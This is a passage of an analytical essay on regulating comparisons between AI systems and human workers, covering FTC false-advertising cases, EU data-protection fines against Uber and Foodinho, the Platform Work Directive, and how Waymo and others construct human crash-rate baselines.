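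His remark doesn't prove that the 2024 figures were false. They described one month, and service may have deteriorated later, or only for difficult problems. But the substantiation rule is limited because it tests the evidence a firm held when it made its claim, and a month of good data might well support a claim about that month. If quality falls a year later, the firm has to stop repeating the claim, but it generally doesn't have to announce the new figures. Customers learned of Klarna's doubts because its chief executive chose to talk about them.

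In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs, and said that a new voice bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union replied that calls were rising, and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer the phones. The union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal. In August the bank apologised, conceded that the jobs were not redundant, and let the staff keep them.

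The bank's claim was discredited within weeks because the staff it concerned could see the call queues and had a union to represent them. Customers had neither advantage. The dispute was also about how many calls staff still had to take, so it did not show whether the bot answered questions as well as they did.

### Enforcement since 2025

The FTC announced the DoNotPay case in September 2024 as part of a sweep called Operation AI Comply, and it has continued to pursue companies that lie about what their AI can do since the change of administration in January 2025. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the FTC to review its past orders and set aside any that unduly burden AI innovation. In December 2025 the agency cancelled an order against Rytr, whose software could write fake customer reviews. Rytr's offence was selling a tool that other people might misuse. According to DiResta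 (2026), in *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation*, the FTC now treats that very differently from lying about what a tool can do.

DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026) counts thirteen FTC cases over exaggerated AI claims from 2024 to May 2026. One was against Workado, which had advertised its software for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC concluded that the true figure was 53%, little better than chance, according to the law firm Benesch. Workado paid no penalty. In August 2026 the FTC (2026) finalised orders against three marketing firms, which will pay a total of $930,000. They had sold an AI service that supposedly chose advertisements by listening to people's conversations, but they supplied only email lists at marked-up prices.

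The case against Air AI is the most relevant to replacing staff. Its software was meant to replace sales representatives, and the company claimed that it sounded like a real human, had "infinite memory" and outperformed human staff, according to DLA Piper (2025). The FTC alleged that some buyers lost as much as $250,000. Most of the charges concerned promised earnings and refunds, so the case was not a clean test of the comparison with human staff. The FTC later announced an $18 million settlement, but the defendants will pay only $50,000 because they could not afford the full amount.

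According to Fleischaker (2026) in *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later*, the SEC has also made it a priority to pursue false statements about AI, and investors have brought their own lawsuits. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement on AI accuracy. As DiResta summarises it, a wrong answer from an AI system is not in itself deceptive, but a company may deceive people by misrepresenting how likely wrong answers are. The statement would not require companies to measure and publish that likelihood.

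### Silence and delay

This approach is attractive mainly because it adds no routine reporting, which spares small deployers the cost of a general duty to disclose. Regulators can concentrate on companies whose claims look suspicious.

But policing only voluntary claims rewards silence. One hospital's software might miss 8% of tumours where its radiologists missed 10%, while another's misses 14% where its radiologists also missed 10%. If the better hospital advertises its result, it has to defend its methods, and a regulator may ask whether the software was given easier scans. The worse hospital avoids this scrutiny by publishing nothing. It would be safer still if it had never measured its error rate, since there would be no embarrassing figures for a court to demand. Experiments by Jin and colleagues suggest that buyers don't reliably punish silence, and a patient in an ambulance has little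 chance to choose between hospitals.

Seven of the eight latest cases in DLA Piper's count concerned claims made to other businesses. The law therefore often protects the deployer who buys an AI product, and only indirectly the people it is used on. A law against deceptive advertising would also have been a poor fit for Michigan's unemployment agency, whose officials defended MiDAS in public but were not selling anything.

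Enforcement is also slow. In January 2022, DoNotPay's chief executive promised the California bar to stop using the phrase "robot lawyer", but the company kept using it. The FTC's order came three years after that promise. Tesla's misleading advertisements began in May 2021, more than four and a half years before the ruling. Presto raised about $55.5 million from investors in September 2022, while it was making misleading statements, and Nasdaq had suspended trading in its shares by the time the SEC issued its order.

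### The defenders' reply

Defenders of the approach can answer that the late cases are its failures, and that the rule mostly works earlier, when a company's lawyer reads a draft advertisement and asks for the evidence. Fleischaker, for example, advises companies to keep test results and performance data from the time they make a claim. Nobody hears about the advertisements that lawyers stop, so it is hard to judge how large this effect is. It is probably largest among established firms and smallest among those most inclined to lie.

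Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and now the agency's chair, made the argument from principle when he voted for the DoNotPay complaint. He wrote in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) that the FTC was holding AI companies to the same standard of honesty as every other industry, and that Congress had given it no power to regulate AI as such. He also doubted that the public would gain from aggressively enforcing lawyers' monopoly against a company that honestly advertised something less than a lawyer. A cheap service that is worse than a professional can still help someone who could not afford one. A compulsory comparison might scare such people away, although it could also show them what they were giving up.

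Defenders of this approach rely on competition to get silent deployers to disclose. The Heritage Foundation's *Time to Reform FTC Advertising Regulation* cites breakfast cereals. When some manufacturers advertised the health benefits of their products, their success led rivals to compete on health too, and the public learned more about food. The same could happen with AI if one bank advertised that its system makes fewer mistakes than the staff it replaced, and customers began to ask other banks about theirs. For that to happen, regulators must not demand so much proof that honest firms give up making claims.

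Competition can't help benefit claimants, who have no other agency to turn to. It also doesn't guarantee that a bank would advertise its error rate, since the bank could advertise something else, such as its opening hours.

A legislature could keep disclosure voluntary but require any firm that claims its AI matches or beats people to publish the comparison behind the claim and define its terms. That rule would have immediately exposed what Presto meant by its "non-intervention" rate. It would also make claims more expensive, and some firms that now boast about their systems would probably say nothing.

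## The case for fixed standards and individual rights instead of comparison

Supporters of fixed standards and individual rights think the comparison with human staff is mostly irrelevant. In their view, a person whose income or benefits depend on a decision has a right to know that software is involved, to hear the reasons, to get a reasonably accurate decision, and to put her case to someone who can reverse it. They think the organisation owes her this however well or badly its previous staff did the job.

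If a benefits office's software wrongly refuses a claim, the claimant gains nothing from learning that the clerks it replaced made more mistakes. The clerks might well have decided her claim correctly, since people and software tend to make mistakes on different cases. If the office can't tell her why it refused her, or has nobody who can change the result, a lower average error rate doesn't make up for that. Similarly, under negligence law, a surgeon who leaves a swab inside a patient can't defend himself by showing that his predecessor did so more often.

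A fixed standard also protects some deployers. Suppose the clerks were exceptionally good and got only 1% of claims wrong, while the software gets 1.5% wrong but answers in two days instead of six weeks. If a competent office can be expected to keep its errors below 2%, the switch has made this office less accurate without wronging anyone, just as a hospital doesn't wrong its patients by replacing a brilliant surgeon with a competent one. A compulsory comparison would still make the change look like a failure.

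Michigan's fraud cases fit this view well, because the claim for damages rested on due process, not on whether the old staff had made fewer mistakes.

### What data-protection law already grants

In the EU, several of these rights already exist under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Article 22 restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. EU Law Analysis (2021), a legal blog, describes two exceptions, which apply when the person has consented or when the decision is necessary for a contract between the person and the organisation. National or EU law can also authorise such decisions. An organisation that relies on consent or a contract must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

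Article 13 of the GDPR requires the organisation to tell people about such decisions when it collects their data, including "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences. Article 15 lets a person ask for the same information later. Neither article mentions an error rate, for software or humans. The GDPR also requires personal data to be accurate, which can cover a score that software gives a worker, but this does not require the organisation to publish how often the data is wrong.

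Most of the important cases concern algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, rate, discipline or dismiss workers.

### Uber's automatic deactivations

In August 2026 the Dutch data-protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for letting software cut drivers off from its app. The case began in 2020, when a human rights group, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, complained to the CNIL, the French data-protection regulator, on behalf of more than 170 drivers, according to the CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). The Dutch authority took over because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. The same complaint had already led to fines of €10 million in 2023, for failing to inform drivers properly, and €290 million in 2024, for transferring their data outside the EU.

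Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software monitored drivers' behavior and customer ratings. It suspended drivers flagged for suspected fraud, for example because they seemed to have taken detours to inflate the fare or accepted trips they didn't mean to complete. Low ratings could also lead to a suspension, and persistently low ratings to permanent removal. The Dutch data protection authority found that Uber had breached Article 22 of the GDPR because no human took part in these decisions, and Article 13 because it had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Monique Verdier, the authority's deputy chair, said that "a computer should not make decisions on its own" when the consequences are so serious.

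Uber disputes both the finding and the size of the fine, Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* (Reuters). The company said that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it did not make them permanent without human review. It denied ever automating permanent removals for low ratings, which directly contradicts the authority's finding. It also called the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected, and said that it had deactivated 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure excludes other years and suspensions for suspected fraud.

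In a statement carried by ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026), Uber said that the authority had examined "historic policies that were discontinued years ago" and that drivers can appeal against Uber's decisions. PersonalData.IO, a Swiss association that helped the drivers obtain their data, says in *Uber Fined 825 Million Euros by the Dutch Data Protection Authority* (2026) that drivers had neither a warning nor any chance to appeal. Both could be right if Uber introduced appeals later. In *When the Algorithm Fires You*, Paganini (2026) expects that the courts will have to establish when the safeguards began.

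Uber has appealed, so the fine could be reduced or annulled, and no court had given a final ruling by October 2026. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* reports that the fine is about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, against a legal maximum of 4%. It also cites a May 2026 analysis that found close to 40% of all GDPR fines by value had been annulled or were under challenge.

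The number of drivers affected may matter for the size of the fine, but it has little to do with whether Uber broke Article 22. Uber also wouldn't have helped its case by proving that its software suspended fewer honest drivers than human managers would have, because a driver's right to human involvement doesn't depend on how good the software is.

In 2023 an Amsterdam court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of non-compliance, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* (2023). The dispute was over transparency towards two drivers whom Uber had dismissed by automated means. In a newer collective claim, described in Rechtspraak's *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, the claimant argues that Uber also breaches Article 22 when it uses software to set a driver's pay for each trip and choose who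 is offered the trip.

### How Foodinho scored its riders

Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, reached similar conclusions about food delivery five years earlier. In June 2021 it fined Foodinho, part of the Glovo group, €2.6 million. According to Wikilabour (2021), an Italian labour-law site, Foodinho had not properly informed its riders how its system worked and had no safeguards to ensure that the algorithms' results were accurate and correct. Inside Privacy's *Italian Supervisory Authority Fines Foodinho Over Its Use of Performance Management Algorithms* adds that the company lacked suitable protection against discriminatory automated decisions and had breached Article 22(3), which guarantees human intervention and a chance to contest the decision.

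The algorithm gave each rider an "excellence score", which Foodinho used to assign shifts. According to *Algorithms and Artificial Intelligence*, an analysis by the law firm Portolano Cavallo, productivity on the platform made up 35% of the score, customers' ratings 15%, orders delivered 10%, and ratings from restaurants and other partners 5%. The remaining 35% depended on working at busy times, and riders could earn it only if they chose at least five busy shifts in seven days.

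If the score was a simple weighted sum, a rider who did everything perfectly but could work only four busy shifts, perhaps because she had children to collect, would have scored at most 65 out of 100. A rider who got half marks from customers but was otherwise perfect would have scored 92.5. The software could have calculated both scores correctly, so an accuracy check that tested only the arithmetic would find nothing wrong. A rider who doesn't know the formula can't tell why another rider gets better shifts.

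The Garante ordered Foodinho to check periodically that its algorithms' results were correct and accurate. A&O Shearman's *Italian data protection authority fines 2 food delivery companies* reports that Deliveroo received a similar order and a €2.5 million fine in a parallel case. These orders require more than announcing that an algorithm exists, since a company has to measure its results to check them. But a company can check its results without publishing them, so a rider might never see what it found.

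The Garante soon investigated Foodinho again. It had the finance police inspect the company and its databases between December 2022 and March 2023, and ordered another inspection in July 2023 after a report about how the riders' app handled their data (Garante, 2024). In November 2024 it fined Foodinho €5 million for unlawfully processing the data of more than 35,000 riders. It also banned the company from using facial recognition data to verify riders' identity, according to the professional news service QuotidianoPiù (2024). The company had also tracked riders' locations after their working hours. QuotidianoPiù noted in a later article that Foodinho had breached the principle that personal data must be accurate. A second, larger fine within about three years suggests that the first was not enough to make the company comply.

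Catalonia has fined Amazon over undisclosed algorithmic management. Since 2021, Spanish law has required companies to tell works councils about the parameters and rules of algorithms that affect working conditions. Workers hold this right collectively, through their representatives. The law does not require companies to disclose how an algorithm's decisions compare with a supervisor's.

### Did any regulator ask about human managers?

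The breaches found against Uber and Foodinho didn't depend on a comparison between software and human managers. The Dutch authority had to establish whether a person had taken part in Uber's decisions, how seriously those decisions affected drivers, and what Uber had told the drivers. In Italy, the Garante could find that Foodinho had explained too little and checked too little without knowing how a human dispatcher would have assigned shifts. The European Data Protection Board's summary of the Dutch decision contains no comparison with human managers, though the full Dutch and Italian decisions may mention earlier human practice.

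These cases are good evidence for a duty to disclose the use of AI. They also support a duty to measure its accuracy, and requiring companies to give workers the results would go only a little further. They offer much less support for a duty to compare AI with humans. The Uber fine, for example, does not show that regulators want companies to benchmark their software against people.

The cases don't show that a comparison would be useless, either. Regulators enforce existing law, and the GDPR doesn't require a comparison. Platform work may also have no earlier human practice to measure, because companies such as Uber relied on software from the start.

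### The Platform Work Directive

The EU's 2024 Platform Work Directive turns much of this case law into detailed rules. It covers companies that organise work through an app or website, and most of its rules on algorithms protect the self-employed as well as employees.

Platforms must tell workers and their representatives which automated systems they use, what kinds of decisions the systems make or support, and what the main parameters are and how much each one counts. Foodinho would have had to disclose that busy shifts made up 35% of the score. Platforms must also state the grounds on which they suspend accounts or refuse payment.

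The directive goes beyond Article 22 on the most serious decisions. Only a human may decide to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, so a platform can't rely on consent or the needs of the contract to automate these decisions. The worker must receive written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. She can then request a review, and the platform has two weeks to give a precise written reply. If the decision infringed her rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is impossible, pay compensation.

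At least every two years, platforms must also evaluate how individual decisions made or supported by their systems affect people's working conditions and equal treatment. Workers' representatives take part and receive the results, which individual workers and national authorities can also request. This is the closest the directive comes to performance reporting. A platform that switched from human dispatchers to software could include a before-and-after comparison in the evaluation, and representatives could press for one, but the directive doesn't require it.

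Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put these rules into national law. Workers generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company, so in a country that has missed the deadline, a driver can't simply rely on the two-week limit against Uber. National courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the European Commission can bring proceedings against late governments. The GDPR applies in the meantime, because an EU regulation needs no national law to take effect.

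However, legislators can weaken the rights this position relies on, and Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the Commission proposed turning it from an individual right into a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. According to PPC Land, the proposal states that an organisation may decide by automated means alone even if a human could have made the decision. The authority's case against Uber would have been harder to make under that text.

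### How much a human reviewer helps

A manager who approves 200 suspensions an hour is technically involved in each decision but has little time to consider it. In March 2025, the Dutch authority addressed this problem in draft guidance that, according to PPC Land, would require reviewers to have real authority to overrule the software and to use it when warranted. The directive similarly requires platforms to give reviewers the competence, training and authority to override automated decisions.

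Even a conscientious reviewer makes mistakes. Suppose software suspends 1,000 drivers for fraud, of whom 900 are guilty and 100 innocent. A reviewer who spots 80% of the innocent drivers but wrongly believes 5% of the guilty ones will reinstate 80 honest drivers and 45 fraudsters. Most people would probably accept that. A reviewer who spots only 20% of the innocent drivers will reinstate 20 of them and the same 45 fraudsters, which is a much worse result. The record of Michigan's investigators suggests there is a real risk that reviewers will perform this badly.

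Advocates of individual rights can answer that a review has value beyond its effect on the error rate. A driver who lost her income over a detour can explain that the road was closed, and someone has to listen and respond. This is reasonable, but it supports a right to be heard more than a ban on automatic decisions. If software alone wrongly suspended 20 drivers and managers working from the same files wrongly suspended 60, requiring managers to decide would cost 40 more drivers their income, at least until they appealed.

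People also have to know about their rights before they can use them. In a survey the Dutch authority published in April 2026, nearly two in five Dutch residents did not know they could ask for human intervention when an automated system makes a decision about them. The Uber drivers had support from a human rights group and a data association, and still waited about six years from their complaint to the fine. The authority acted because of the complaint, but a compulsory report could have alerted it without one.

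### The reply from supporters of comparison

Supporters of comparison can accept all these rights and still object that an accuracy figure means little without a reference point. Suppose a delivery platform discloses that 3% of its suspensions are mistakes. A rider can't tell from this whether the software made things worse. If the dispatchers it replaced were wrong 1% of the time, her union has a good argument for bringing them back. If they were wrong 8% of the time, the union would be better off asking for improvements to the software. A court assessing the harm the change caused would also need the dispatchers' error rate.

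A fixed standard can also hide a decline. Suppose the platform makes 10,000 suspensions a year and the law tolerates an error rate of 5%. The dispatchers wrongly suspended 100 riders a year, and the software wrongly suspends 300, which is still well within the limit of 500. Even if the platform gives every rider notice, reasons and a review, 200 more people a year lose some income before anyone corrects the mistake, and the platform doesn't have to disclose the increase.

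A legislature will probably set the 5% figure by looking at what competent people achieve, since it can't derive the number from the idea of a right. Britain did this when it chose the "careful and competent" human driver as its standard for driverless cars. A fixed standard would then still involve a comparison with humans, but its defenders can prefer it because a regulator would make that comparison once, publicly, and against competent practice. If each company instead compared its AI with whichever staff it happened to have, a weak firm could claim success by beating its own poor record. The regulator's approach does require someone to collect data on human performance before the standard is set, and again as the work changes.

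The two approaches are easier to combine than their supporters sometimes suggest. Uber has stopped the practices the authority fined it for and now says that people review its decisions. If it kept its files, it could have reviewers re-examine a sample of the old automatic suspensions under the current process. That would show how often the software suspended drivers whom a person would have cleared, without weakening drivers' right to a human decision. The result would be useful to the drivers seeking compensation in the class action that PersonalData.IO is preparing, and perhaps to Uber, if the software was usually right.

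## Which humans are a fair baseline?

The invented benefits office's software gets 3.0% of its decisions wrong. It looks like a success compared with the clerks it replaced, who got 5.6% wrong. But the office could also compare it with other people, and the table gives an invented error rate for each group it might choose.

| Human baseline | Error rate | Question the comparison answers |
|---|---|---|
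| The clerks the software replaced | 5.6% | Did this office's decisions get better or worse? |
| All benefits clerks in the country | 4.0% | Would decisions improve if every office made the same change? |
| The office's best clerks | 1.5% | How accurate can this work get? |
| A careful and competent clerk | 2.0% | Is the software good enough to decide claims at all? |
| Clerks who use the software as an aid | 2.4% | Does the office gain accuracy by removing the clerks? |

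The software does better than the first two groups and worse than the other three. All five comparisons would be accurate, so a law that required only "a comparison with human performance" would let the office choose the most flattering one.

### What each baseline is good for

The replaced clerks are the most important baseline for the office's own claimants, who can tell whether the change left them better or worse off only by comparing the software with the clerks it replaced. This baseline is a poor way to compare offices, though, because two offices with the same software could publish opposite results if one had started with much better clerks.

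The average of everyone who does the task, known as the status quo baseline, suits a government deciding whether to encourage the software across the country. But a few bad performers can make the average much worse. Suppose 90 out of 100 drivers crash once every million miles and the other 10 crash 21 times. If they all drive equally far, the average is 3 crashes per million miles. A driverless car with 2 crashes per million miles beats that average but crashes twice as often as most of the drivers. *Exploring the Potential Safety Impact of Automated Driving Systems Using Naturalistic Data* (2026), a Virginia Tech dissertation, raises the same difficulty and asks whether society is willing to accept the current risk on American roads, where more than 40,000 people die each year.

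Comparing software with the best clerks shows what the office might achieve by training or hiring people instead. But the office can easily mistake luck for skill when choosing those clerks. Suppose it has 50 clerks who each decide 2,000 claims a year and have the same true error rate of 5.6%. By chance alone, the clerk with the best record will typically have a recorded error rate of about 4.4%. The office can avoid this mistake by picking its best clerks on one year's results and measuring them on the next year's.

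A normative baseline is how well a competent person should perform, rather than how well people actually do. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses one for driverless cars. It requires ministers to write a statement of safety principles, which must aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". British courts already apply almost the same standard to people, since a motorist is guilty of careless driving if she falls below the level of a competent and careful driver.

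The Act also requires the principles to aim for safer roads in Great Britain than there would be without the vehicles, which is a status quo test. A car could pass one test and fail the other. A car that crashed slightly less often than the average driver would probably make the roads safer but could still be worse than a careful driver. A car that drove as well as a careful driver could add to the number of crashes if it mostly attracted people who used to take the bus.

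The Act doesn't give a crash rate for a careful and competent driver. A court doesn't need one to judge a single incident, but a regulator has to define "careful and competent" in measurable terms to check whether a fleet meets the standard.

Comparing the software with people who have the same tools tests whether removing the people was a good idea. In the table, clerks using the software make fewer mistakes than the software alone. An office that replaced its clerks could truthfully report that it had cut its error rate from 5.6% to 3.0%, but if it had kept them and given them the software, the rate would have fallen to 2.4%, and 600 fewer people a year would have received a wrong decision. The office may still decide that the clerks cost too much, but the comparison would show how much accuracy it gave up to save the money. Clinical researchers face the same choice between comparing software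 with doctors working alone and comparing it with doctors who use it.

### How Waymo builds its baseline

Driverless taxis have the most fully developed baseline so far. Waymo uses a status quo baseline, comparing its crash rate with that of all human drivers in the areas it serves. It has to make several adjustments before the two rates are comparable.

Waymo counts its own crashes using the reports it must send to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. In 41% of its reported collisions with other vehicles or objects, every vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mph. Few people would call the police about such a minor collision, so comparing all of Waymo's reports with police records would make its cars look far more dangerous than they are. The company therefore focuses on crashes that injure someone or set off an airbag. It counts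 these regardless of fault, but leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car or the car was legally parked, because police data would not count the car in those cases either.

Waymo bases its human crash rate on state records of police-reported crashes and official estimates of miles driven, both from the counties where its cars operate. It counts only passenger vehicles and excludes freeways, where its cars have driven relatively little. Freeways generally have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, so including them would lower the human crash rate and make Waymo look worse for a reason unrelated to how well its cars drive. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps*, by Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, describes the separate freeway baselines that Waymo's researchers have since prepared.

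The next adjustment accounts for where in a city the driving happens. Suppose people have 6 crashes per million miles in the centre and 2 in the suburbs, and do a quarter of their driving in the centre. Their average is 3. A robotaxi fleet that does three-quarters of its driving in the centre needs a baseline of 5, the rate people would have if they split their driving the same way. If the fleet has 4 crashes per million miles, it looks worse than people before the adjustment and better after it.

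Waymo reweights the human crash rate this way, according to where its own cars drive. In *Dynamic Benchmarks*, Chen, Scanlon and colleagues tested the method on more than 20 million miles of Waymo's driving. It raised the human rate by 10% to 47% in San Francisco, depending on crash severity, and by 12% to 20% in Maricopa County, which includes Phoenix. In Los Angeles the effect ranged from a 7% decrease to a 34% increase. The adjustment usually helps Waymo, but it is reasonable because taxis go where their customers are, which is often in busy districts.

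Waymo then corrects for injury crashes that people don't report to the police. NHTSA estimates that 32% go unreported, so Waymo counts every 68 reported crashes as about 100, which raises the human rate by almost half. This adjustment is the most open to question because the 32% is a national estimate, and Waymo acknowledges that under-reporting may differ between cities.

Finally, the company counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then collide, they have had one crash in 200 miles between them, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A robotaxi that also crashes once in 100 miles is as crash-prone as they are, but it will seem twice as bad if someone compares its rate with one crash in 200 miles. In 2022, police in the United States recorded 5,930,496 crashes involving 10,528,849 vehicles over about 3.2 trillion miles, which is 1.9 crashes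 or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. The second figure is the right one to compare with a single company's fleet, because the company counts every crash that any of its cars is in.

### Results through June 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the human baseline of 3.77, which is the rate for average human drivers on the same kinds of street.

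Waymo's rate is still lower without the under-reporting correction. The human rate would then be about 2.56 and the reduction 74%. Waymo applies no such correction to crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle, and its rate for those is 0.29 per million miles against 1.61 for humans, also an 82% reduction. Chance is not a plausible explanation either. If Waymo's true rate stayed the same, random variation would normally produce between about 155 and 210 injury crashes over this distance.

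The choice of location greatly affects the comparison. The human baseline is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco but 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo's rate of 0.67 in San Francisco is 90% below the local baseline but would be only 66% below Phoenix's.

Waymo's advantage also varies with the type of crash. Its cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than the baseline would predict, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. Rear-end crashes account for 88 of its roughly 182 injury crashes.

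### A driver who is sober and paying attention

The average for human drivers includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Waymo also compares its cars with a stricter model called NIEON, for "non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict". It represents how quickly a sober driver already watching the danger would react, and how she would brake or steer. No real person drives this attentively all the time, because even careful drivers sometimes look away. Waymo's researchers reconstruct a dangerous situation on a computer, then check whether the model and the company's software would each have avoided the collision.

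In June 2026, Waymo (2026) announced a more realistic version called the Reference Driver, developed with the Delft University of Technology. Waymo describes it as a benchmark for a careful, competent human driver, which is close to the wording of the British Act. The model can show how a careful driver would respond once a dangerous situation begins. It doesn't show how often careful drivers get into dangerous situations, and they avoid many of them by slowing down early.

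Waymo doesn't publish a crash rate for NIEON drivers, because it would need to know how many miles people drive while unimpaired and attentive. Police records show how many drivers in crashes were drunk, at least when an officer noticed, but nobody records how many miles drunk drivers cover without crashing. Attention is even harder to measure because it varies during a single trip.

*Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, describes a study in which Noah Goodall estimated the crash rate of a "model driver" who is sober, rested, attentive and cautious. Goodall used research in which instruments recorded people's everyday driving to estimate how much less often they crashed in that state, then lowered the overall crash rate accordingly.

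Waymo's figures also allow a rough comparison with careful drivers that doesn't require knowing how many miles drunk or distracted people drive. To match Waymo's injury rate, careful drivers would have to avoid 82% of the injury crashes that average drivers have. If they avoided half, their rate would be about 1.9 per million miles, still nearly three times Waymo's. Careful drivers may avoid more than half, but they can't prevent some of the crashes that other people cause. So Waymo's cars are probably safer than careful drivers too, though nobody has measured the margin well.

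### Taxi drivers and newer cars

Waymo's cars mostly compete with taxi and ride-hailing drivers, the nearest equivalent to replaced staff. Waymo says it can't use these drivers as a baseline because no public data cover both their crashes and their mileage across a wide range of outcomes.

Others have compared driverless cars only with ride-hail drivers. Cruise, a former driverless taxi company, used a crash rate that the University of Michigan Transportation Research Institute had calculated from 5.6 million miles of human ride-hail driving. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared crashes per million miles in San Francisco with those of human drivers for Uber and other ride-hail services. Waymo's driverless cars crashed less often than the human benchmark, and Cruise's crashed significantly more often, although both companies offered the same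 service. Test cars with a safety driver on board had almost the same crash rate as Uber drivers. It is therefore possible to use professional drivers as a baseline, at least for crash rates in San Francisco.

The insurer Swiss Re and Waymo compared Waymo's cars with all human-driven vehicles and with those from the 2018 to 2021 model years, which more often have features such as automatic emergency braking. Their study covered 25 million miles and used insurance claims instead of police reports. Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than all human-driven vehicles. The reductions were 86% and 90% against the newer vehicles.

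These figures imply that people in the newer cars made roughly a seventh fewer property claims and a fifth fewer injury claims than drivers in general. Better tools, or perhaps the kind of people who buy new cars, made a real difference, but it was small compared with the gap between people and Waymo. The study only partly shows what drivers could do with Waymo's tools, because none of those cars had its sensors or software.

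### Rules for a fair comparison

In *RAVE Checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2024), researchers from universities, insurers and driverless car companies agreed on fifteen recommendations for comparisons of this kind, covering quality and validity, transparency, and interpretation. RAVE stands for Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation. Waymo says it designed its own comparison to comply with the checklist, and work has started on an international standard that grew partly out of it.

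The checklist first recommends that researchers count the same events over the same kind of activity for humans and the automated system, which is the purpose of most of Waymo's adjustments. When researchers can't remove a bias, they should test how much it affects the result or lean towards understating the automated system's safety. They should report statistical uncertainty, describe which system they studied and where, and document their steps well enough for someone with the same data to repeat them. They should also be cautious about drawing conclusions about severe crashes from minor ones, because the two often have different causes.

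The checklist recommends reporting crashes per mile rather than miles per crash, a choice that can change a reader's impression. Suppose one driverless car goes a million miles between crashes where people go 750,000, and another goes 500,000 where people go 250,000. The first has cut crashes per mile by 25% and the second by half, but measured in miles per crash, both have gained the same 250,000 miles.

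Most of this would also apply in a benefits office. If the office counted its clerks' errors only from successful appeals, but had auditors check all the software's decisions, it would make the same mistake as comparing police reports with Waymo's minor bumps. The clerks would look better than they were, because many people who wrongly lose benefits never appeal.

Outside driving, human baselines are often much weaker. In *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 baselines from tests of foundation models, the general-purpose systems behind products such as chatbots. They judged each against a checklist of how researchers should design, carry out and report a baseline, and concluded that existing methods are neither rigorous nor well documented enough to measure differences between people and models reliably, even though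 people often describe the models as "superhuman".

A deployer should be wary of using its supplier's human baseline. A benefits office that buys a model because it beat humans on a reading test knows little about how those humans compare with its own clerks, or whether the test resembled the claims they handle.

### Independent checks and critics

Waymo's own staff did most of the research behind its comparison. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, checked the comparison with a different method in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Waymo adjusts the human figures upwards to include unreported crashes, whereas IIHS left those figures alone and removed driverless crashes that a reasonable person would not have reported to the police. It kept only 22% of the 736 crashes it examined, which involved several companies.

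Over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, Waymo's cars were in 64 crashes that met the study's criteria, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers. They had 81% fewer injury crashes, almost exactly the reduction Waymo reports for a longer period. The overall reduction was 71% in Los Angeles but only 35% in San Francisco, and Waymo's rate in Austin was 4% higher than the human rate, though the sample was small. Waymo didn't run the study, but two of the institute's researchers had helped write the RAVE checklist with Waymo's staff, so they aren't complete outsiders.

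IIHS could calculate crash rates only for Waymo, because the other companies don't publish their mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage, so it can include every company that reports crashes. This method can show that intersection crashes make up a smaller share of crashes for driverless cars than for human drivers, but a company's share can also be smaller just because its cars have more crashes of every other kind.

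In January 2026, before the IIHS study came out, the journalist David Zipper interviewed several independent researchers for a Bloomberg article, *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*. Henry Liu, an engineering professor at the University of Michigan, said that he had not seen an unbiased, transparent analysis. He also thought it unfair to compare Waymo's driving, mostly on streets with limits of 35 mph or less, with human driving on faster roads. Waymo's exclusion of freeways addresses much of his second point, though some city streets are faster than others. On his first point, Waymo now publishes the data behind its results and IIHS has done its own analysis, but both still rely on the mileage that Waymo reports. An ordinary error in that figure would hardly matter, because Waymo's injury rate would be as high as the human baseline only if its cars had driven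 under 50 million miles instead of 271 million.

Phil Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, pointed out that about half of Waymo's mileage in California is driven without passengers, so there are fewer people in its cars to get hurt. This probably lowers Waymo's injury figures. But it can't explain the fall in crashes that set off airbags, because Waymo's airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside.

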